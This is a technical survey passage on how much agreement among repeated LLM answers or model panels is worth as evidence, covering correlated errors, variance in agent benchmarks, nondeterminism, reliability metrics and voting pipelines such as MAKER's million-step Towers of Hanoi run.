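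### Agreement where no answer is true

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran a control in which agreement could not reflect knowledge. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told the models to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

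Some pairs of models reached a kappa of about 0.35. For two models that each picked all four letters equally often, this would mean agreeing 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A shared preference for one letter cannot explain the extra agreement, because kappa already corrects for it. Something in the strings must have led both models to the same choice, perhaps a letter that happened to appear in the string.

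Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share biases as well as knowledge. The control shows that two models can agree far more often than chance would predict when neither has any information, but it does not show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause.

### Errors that different models share

Polling several models would help more if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

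| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which cause two models that both give the true answer to be counted as making the same error. Such cases make up a larger share of accurate models' errors because these models make fewer real ones.

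A vote can therefore be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% would be weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models have knowledge that is lost in the vote.

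### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the most common choice among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6.

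On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two others, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But users without an answer key don't know which model is best. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first dataset, so a user who picked one at random would expect to do worse than the panel.

All nine models agreed on 319 items, and their shared answer was right on 90.9% of them, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. Unanimity was therefore informative, but much less so than it would have been if the models' votes were independent. Kohli calculates that unanimous answers would then have been right 99.99% of the time, which is one error in 10,000 instead of about one in 11.

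A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations to check product data for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family was more useful than adding another prompt.

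*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows that the number of effective votes does not predict how accurate a vote will be. The models in the study judged which of two responses was better, on a general test (RewardBench) and a safety test (PKU-SafeRLHF).

| Panel | Effective votes, general | Vote correct, general | Effective votes, safety | Vote correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
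| Five small open-weight models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Those three, three Gemini models and the five small ones | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On the general test, the panel of three frontier models was the most accurate even though their votes overlapped most, because each model was right about 92% of the time. Adding weaker models made the votes more independent but lowered the models' average accuracy. On the safety test, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues say in their introduction that mixing gave the highest accuracy, but this was true only on the safety test.

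A better voting rule can partly correct for models making the same errors. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, and two of them always give the same answer. If those two say yes and the third says no, a rule that assumes independence gives yes a 70% chance. But the two matching votes provide only as much evidence as one, so the correct figure is 50%. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) estimate which models tend to vote together and adjust the result. They prove that in some cases, as more models vote, the best rule's error rate approaches zero while the error rate of a rule that assumes independence does not. Their method beat the standard rules on three real tasks. In Kohli's tests, however, established rules recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared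 errors. Neither approach can identify an error that every model makes.

### Numerical estimates

Pooling has worked better for numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. In an experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used 960 prompts and eight estimation tasks, pooling reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points, whether the estimates came from one model or several. The models also tended to give wider confidence intervals when their estimates were further off, though the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.57.

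In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) compared combining estimates from different models with combining repeated estimates from one model. Three models estimated people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of products from 100 photographs of each kind. For the weights and masses, each model also gave 15 estimates at each of five temperatures. The median of three temperature-zero estimates, one from each model, was about as accurate as the median of all the sampled estimates and required far fewer model calls. Combining repeated estimates from a single model improved its accuracy only slightly.

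In one example, two of the models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any model's own estimate. Repeated draws from one model cannot correct its bias this way.

The median of the three models' estimates beat 68% of individual estimates on average. This is an easy standard to meet, because the median of three numbers can never be further from the truth than both of the others. The median's errors were also large. For product prices, it was off by an average of 88% of the true price when the models saw only the photograph. Adding the product's name roughly halved this error, to 45%.

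Pooled models have also done well at forecasting. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the combined probability forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 people. But the comparison covered only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference.

### Consistent behaviour in agents

Repeated runs of an agent can agree in the steps they take as well as in their final answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models as agents that could search and read a small set of documents. Each model answered 200 questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. On questions where a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions where they followed four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

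Mehta then compared two ways of using three runs: taking a vote, and answering only if all three runs agreed.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | When all three agree | Questions answered under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

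For three of the models, agreement was much more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing an answer. However, the agent leaves many questions unanswered that it could have got right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been right on about 71% of the questions it skipped. Agreement still detected wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. On a set of 100 questions, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

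Consistent behaviour and correct answers go together partly because easy questions produce both. Mehta therefore looked separately at 36 hard questions, on which the four models averaged less than 40%. Models behaved consistently on these questions in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Only one person reviewed the cases, so the 30% is approximate.

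That leaves about 36 real errors in the 61 cases. The error rate is high partly because Mehta classed questions as hard when the models mostly got them wrong. With the original scoring, three of the four models did worse on hard questions when they behaved consistently. When Mehta switched to a rule that gives credit for matching words, all four did better when they behaved consistently. The evidence that consistency predicts lower accuracy on hard questions is therefore weak, but the remaining errors show that an agent can repeat the same steps and reach the same wrong answer.

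### When agreement is evidence

The value of agreement depends on how much more consistent a model's answers are when it is right than when it is wrong. In this invented example, a model answers questions from two fields, repeating each question ten times.

| | Familiar field | Field with a common misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is right | 70% | 30% |
| All ten draws agree when it is right | 80% | 80% |
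| All ten draws agree when it is wrong | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 95% | 36% |

Ten matching answers look the same in both fields. The difference comes from the values in the first and third rows, which a user cannot determine from a single pool of answers. An evaluator can estimate them by testing the model on questions with known answers from the same field.

Agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct when the model is usually right on similar questions and its errors are spread over many possible answers, as they often are on word problems. It is weak evidence when there are only two options or when a misconception is common in the training data. In those cases, agreement between models from different companies adds less evidence than agreement between the same number of independent sources would.

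Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a question has only one correct answer and the sampled answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, so the user knows to check the answer elsewhere.

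## Repeated runs as a measure of variance

Disagreement between runs helps a user decide whether to trust a single answer and how far to trust a benchmark score. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks today and 64 tomorrow, the four extra passes may be luck. Running each task several times shows how much the score varies by chance.

### Differences between tasks and differences between runs

Suppose an evaluator picks a task at random, runs it once and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the average success rate over all tasks is μ, the variance of that result is μ(1 − μ), and it has two parts:

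μ(1 − μ) = variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p)

The first part, the task variance, is large when some tasks are much harder than others. The second, the run variance, is large when the same task often passes in one run and fails in the next. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive what this means for an average score over M tasks with n runs each:

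variance of the score = (task variance + run variance / n) / M

Extra runs reduce only the variance due to differences between runs, while extra tasks also reduce the variance due to differences between tasks. The square root of the total variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true average.

Evaluators who treat repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks make their scores look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average score of 48.25%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

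The formula applies when the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the requests a company might receive. More runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. If only these particular tasks matter, the task variance drops out of the formula, and enough runs can make the error as small as desired.

### How much a set of draws is worth

The share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks is called the intraclass correlation:

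r = task variance / μ(1 − μ)

It equals the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task. The formula for the effective votes of a panel also applies here. For estimating the average, n draws on each question are worth this many independent ones:

effective number of draws = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Bay and Yearick estimated r at 0.48 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, using the 10,000 draws per question that Brown and colleagues had collected.

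| Draws per question | Effective number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 2.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.08 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.08 here. With 128 questions and an average success rate of 27%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points with one draw per question and 2.7 with 10,000 draws per question. One draw on each of 267 different questions would give the same precision as 1.28 million answers to the original 128.

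The figure of two applies only to estimating the average over questions of this kind. When measuring the success rate on one particular question, all 10,000 independent draws count in full. The later draws also helped solve questions with a verifier, since pass@k was still rising at 10,000 draws.

### When to add tasks and when to add runs

To estimate an average with a fixed number of runs, the best choice is one run on each of as many tasks as possible. But someone has to write and check each new task. If that costs as much as c runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task about

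n = √(c(1 − r) / r)

times. With r at 0.48, this is about three runs per task if a new task costs as much as ten runs, and about ten if it costs as much as 100. Bay and Yearick's simpler rule is to take about 1/r draws per question, which is two here, and spend the rest of the budget on more questions. A single run per task also gives no estimate of r, so at least some tasks need two.

To measure reliability, an evaluator has to repeat the same task, often many more times than usual. An agent that passes a task five times out of five could still have a success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would pass all five runs in about one of every 20 sets of five. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95% takes 59 consecutive passes.

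### What an average hides

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Agent A might have an 80% chance of passing each task, while agent B always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| All five runs pass (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of five passes (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
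| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of draws in five | 5 | 1 |

Extra runs of agent B don't improve the estimate of its average because it always gets the same result on a given task. This consistency also makes B the better choice for unattended work, especially once its owner knows which tasks it fails. Agent A is better for someone who can check results and try again.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But the measured rate fell on 126 tasks, rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, though the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks, whereas chance alone would produce about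 25.

The two versions had similar pass@5 scores and almost identical pass@20 scores. Training therefore seems to have mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, which is consistent with much of the evidence on reinforcement learning.

### What two calls per question reveal

An evaluator can separate the two kinds of variance with only two runs per question. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, does this for yes/no decisions and works out how much a majority vote could help. The evaluator asks the model each question in a set with known answers twice, then counts how often both answers are right, both are wrong, or only one is right.

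The two calls disagree on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), so the run variance is half the overall disagreement rate. Subtracting this from μ(1 − μ) gives the task variance. In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions twice.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls right | 720 | 800 |
| One right, one wrong | 200 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 160 |
| Accuracy of one call | 82% | 82% |
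| Possible accuracy of a vote of three | 83.1% to 89.6% | 80.4% to 83.9% |

Most of model D's errors are stable, so voting can correct few of them. More of model C's errors are due to chance, and voting will certainly help if these proportions hold for all such questions.

The ranges follow from the formula for a vote of three, which is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Averaging this over questions requires the averages of p² and p³. Two calls per question give the average of p², because both are right with probability p², but they only limit the average of p³ to a range. The ends of that range give the best and worst possible results for the vote.

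Three votes can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. They always improve accuracy if disagreements are more than twice as common as double errors. In the table, the case with 200 disagreements and 80 double errors meets this condition, while the case with 40 disagreements and 160 double errors falls far short of it.

These rules describe the whole set of questions, not individual questions. A model guessing at random gets a question wrong twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two wrong answers do not prove that the error is stable.

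Liu tested the method with three small open-weight models on two tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B's repeated answers differed on about 0.6% of questions, so three votes could add at most 0.46 percentage points at 95% confidence. In two other settings, the method predicted gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, and the gains measured with a third call on some of the questions were 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guarantees were correct but cautious because they allow for the least favourable distribution of difficulty.

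Voting changed which model scored higher on the second task. With one call, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.2, but after five votes it was 1.04 points ahead.

With more than two possible answers, the lower limit still holds but the upper one does not, because the correct answer can win a plurality with less than half the votes. Two calls also give much less information about the result of a very large vote, because that result depends on how many questions have a success rate just above or just below one half.

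### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents have many chances to take a different path, and studies from 2026 found large differences between their runs. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. One model, GLM-5.1, was run five times on each of the 32 combinations, and the results were verified with tests and other automatic checks.

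| Runs passed, out of five | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

The average success rate is 72.5%. The model passed 15 of the 32 combinations in every run, 16 in only some runs, and one in none.

These counts are enough to split the variance between runs and tasks. If a combination has c passes in five runs, c(5 − c)/20 is an unbiased estimate of its p(1 − p). The average of these estimates, 0.128, is the run variance. The task variance is about 0.074, so r is about 0.37, and five runs per combination estimate the average about as precisely as two independent runs would. The estimate is rough because the 32 combinations come from only 16 scenarios.

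The benchmark's overall quality score hardly showed this instability, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across the five runs. Lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out over 32 combinations, and the automatic checks make up only one sixth of the score. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves consistently on any one task.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found similar instability on 108 long professional tasks. They sorted scores into pass, partial and fail. Over five runs, 18% to 46% of tasks changed category, depending on the agent. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes met all the paper's criteria for a trustworthy result, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

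The share of unstable tasks depends on the number of runs, so studies that use different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. A task with a success rate of 0.9 gives mixed results 41% of the time in five runs and 65% of the time in ten.

Run variance also affects comparisons between agents. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent's score varied by up to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Variation of this size is unsurprising, because on a benchmark of 500 tasks with a run variance of 0.1, chance alone gives the score from a single run a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The scores of two equally good agents would then differ by more than 3.9 points about one time in 20.

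### What makes computer-use agents vary

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of this variation. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

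They then changed one part of the setup at a time and ran each task three times. Each cell gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks passed in all three runs.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes in two of the runs | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
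| Up to five retries, told only of failure | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, which suggests that agents sometimes fail because they choose a reasonable interpretation that the scoring program rejects. However, the researchers could see the scoring program when they wrote the clearer instructions, and they used the scoring results to write the specific feedback. Users who don't know exactly what they want could not provide such instructions or feedback.

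A higher share of tasks passed every time may also reflect greater ability instead of greater consistency. Dividing the second number in each cell by the first separates the two by giving the share of successful runs that came from tasks the agent always passed. With clearer instructions, this share rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. Kimi succeeded more often with clearer instructions but was no more consistent, as its share went from 70% to 69%.

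Different plans are another source of variation. The researchers started from the clearer instructions and gave the agent a plan based on a summary of what had worked and failed in earlier runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks passed every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell slightly for Claude, from 67.3% to 66.2%. A fixed plan therefore helps only if it suits the agent, and finding good plans here required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded.

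### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Runs at temperature zero still differ, mainly because batching on the server changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". "Eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so rounding can reverse their order. Long answers have more of these near-ties. If an answer has 20, each with a 2% chance of reversing, about a third of the runs will diverge somewhere.

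Joshi and colleagues list other causes, including different hardware, software updates and providers that replace a model without changing its name. They cite Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Some argue that developers should not aim for identical output by default. A system can be reproducible in a weaker sense if the probability of each answer stays the same from day to day, even though individual answers differ. This weaker kind is enough for measuring success rates. Identical output is more useful for finding bugs, but it can be the same wrong answer every time.

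Even fully repeatable model output would not be enough to make an agent's results repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open-weight agents at temperature zero with software that prevents the batching effect. The cells have the same format as in the previous table.

| Agent | Normal sampling | Deterministic output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% |
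| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% |

When their output was made deterministic, two agents became more reliable and one became less reliable. Even then, only 57% to 71% of successful runs came from tasks that the agent passed all three times. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer environment, where a window that opens slightly later changes the screenshot and therefore the model's input.

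### Proposed measures of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether every run succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

| Area | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
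| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. It is 1 for a task that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that passes half the time. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the score falls as the variance between runs, p̂(1 − p̂), rises. An agent that fails every task scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. The score is also too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that passes at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead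 of 0. GLM-5.1's results in the coding scenarios above would score 0.59.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general assistant tasks (GAIA) and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Many handled failing tools better than reworded instructions.

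Differences in temperature settings weaken the comparison of consistency between models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but this was not possible for reasoning models, which ran at their providers' default settings. Some of the measured variation in reasoning models may therefore come from ordinary sampling, which the zero temperature removed for the others. Newer models are more often reasoning models, so this may hide some of the progress in consistency. The τ-bench results also rest on very few tasks, and each benchmark used only one agent program.

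### Three successes in ten attempts

Tests of dangerous abilities often consist of a few expensive runs on one difficult task. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the institute's 32-step test range in three of ten attempts. The range is a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish.

Three successes in ten attempts give an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These limits are valid only if the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take around 80 attempts.

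The result shows that the model could complete this attack under the test conditions. Even one success would be good evidence of this, because a 32-step sequence is very hard to complete by guessing. Three successes also make it unlikely that the success rate is below a few percent.

The seriousness of the result depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. At the lower limit of 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. At 30%, they would do so 97% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying without being caught therefore doesn't need a reliable model. Someone who needs three successes in a row would get them 28% of the time at the upper limit and almost never at the lower limit.

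Ten attempts per model are too few for most comparisons. If two equally capable models make 10 attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes will come from the same model about 21% of the time.

The test also provides no estimate of task variance, because all ten attempts were on the same range. Another network might have a weakness the model always finds or a defence it never gets past. A thousand more attempts would give a precise success rate on this range, but estimating how often the model could break into other networks requires testing it on more of them.

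## Redundant pipelines that vote

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and cannot undo a mistake, would finish a 32-step task like the attack above in about 38% of its runs. Even at 99% per step, the chance of making no error is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps. Redundant pipelines try to reach such low error rates by drawing several answers at each step and voting before they move on.

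### One step per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The player of this puzzle uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models asked for the whole solution at once usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

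MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. The program discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format.
3. It counts votes for identical answers and keeps drawing until one answer leads every other by k votes.
4. The winning position becomes the input for the next move.

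The strategy in the prompt leaves the model little to work out. If the smallest disk was not the last to move, the model should move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move with another disk. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, not whether it can find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could do the same job.

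Asking for one move at a time keeps each prompt short and makes voting affordable. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would write out 1,000 correct moves in a single answer only about once in 23,000 tries. Votes count only if whole answers match, so the cost of collecting enough votes grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

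### The race between two answers

The chance that a vote picks the right answer follows from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet repeatedly until one has won a fixed amount from the other. Suppose each draw is right with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, because different wrong answers would split their votes.

If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k votes itself. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w + k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has one mirror image, so the odds that the right answer wins the race are also (p/(1 − p))^k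 to 1. For s steps with independent errors, this gives

chance of no error = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

At 99% accuracy per step, the odds that the vote picks the correct answer are 99^k to 1, where k is the lead required to win. With a lead of three, the odds are 970,299 to 1, so a million steps produce about one error on average.

| Lead required | No error in a million steps, 99% per step | No error in a million steps, 99.9% per step | Average votes per step at 99% |
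|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 37% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 36% | 99.9% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 99% | above 99.9% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a 95% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion.

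### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but the team projected that GPT-4.1-mini would be by far the cheapest for the whole task. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B would have cost even less, but its provider's service was less reliable.

They ran the full task with GPT-4.1-mini and a lead of three. The first draw for each move used a temperature of 0 and the rest used 0.1. The program discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format. Each move required at least three answers, for a total of more than 3.1 million. The program completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

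The draws at each step used a temperature of 0.1, which made them nearly greedy. A token that is twice as probable as another at a temperature of 1 is about 1,000 times as probable at 0.1. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, repeated draws are therefore likely to make the same mistake.

In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This is consistent with independent errors, but also with a true rate of up to 3 steps in 10,000 being wrong both times, or about 300 in the whole task. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues included overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded those answers.

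This filter works because it turns some wrong answers into missing ones, which another call can replace. Missing answers are also much easier to analyse. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) proves when a network of agents can recover from missing answers, but states that its theory does not cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The program lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some draws the model misread the bottom disk of one stack as the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto a stack whose top disk was number 2. These draws disagreed about the resulting position, so their votes were split between two wrong answers. Extra draws after the vote confirmed that the right answer was the most common. Both wrong answers broke the rules of the puzzle, so a simple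 legality check could have rejected them without a vote.

### Errors that more votes cannot remove

The formula above assumes the same success rate at every step. Suppose instead that the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time on one step in 100,000, and has a success rate of 99% on all other steps. About ten steps in a million then fail, whatever lead the vote requires. On each of these steps, the odds that the wrong answer wins are 64 to 1 with a required lead of three, and 256 to 1 with a lead of four. The chance of a million-step run without errors is at most about one in 20,000, even though the average success rate per step has fallen only from 99% to 98.9992%.

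*LEAD* (2026) found that on certain hard steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces have to swap sides, voting until one answer led by three votes did not help because the model kept agreeing on the same wrong move. *LEAD* improved results by having the model work out a few moves ahead before the program chose one, which changed the information behind each vote.

MAKER could therefore succeed only if none of its million steps was of this kind, or at least if the shared error never won the vote. Preliminary tests on multiplication, where models also had to break the problem into parts, were promising and gave perfect results on five-digit numbers. But less uniform tasks have more kinds of steps, and a shared error on any one of them is enough to spoil a run.

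### Estimating how often a pipeline fails

An evaluator can look for shared errors by drawing repeatedly at each step and counting the steps on which several draws are all wrong. If errors are independent, the share of such steps should be close to the product of the separate error rates. In the example above, the counts for a million steps would be:

| Draws per step | Steps with every draw wrong, if all have a 1% error rate | The same with ten shared errors |
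|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,008 |
| 2 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |

The problem is hard to see with one or two draws per step but obvious with five. A joint failure rate above the product of the individual failure rates may only mean that some steps are harder than others. The evaluator should therefore draw many more answers at the steps that failed repeatedly. If the right answer is still the most common one there, more votes would help. The expected number of failures in a run is the sum of each step's chance of a wrong vote.

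This method needs many steps with known answers. A sample of 10,000 steps would include one of the shared errors in the example only about 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that shared errors are rare enough for a million-step run to succeed 95% of the time, an evaluator would have to check about 60 million steps and find no shared errors.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA about programs written by separate teams. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that such programs fail independently.

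A simple calculation can account for joint failures. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a panel of nine agents that err independently most of the time but sometimes enter a shared failure state with a different error rate. Suppose each agent's error rate is normally 5% but rises to 90% in the shared state. Without shared failures, a majority of the nine would be wrong about 33 times in a million. If the shared state occurs on just 1% of questions, that rises to about 10,000 times in a million.

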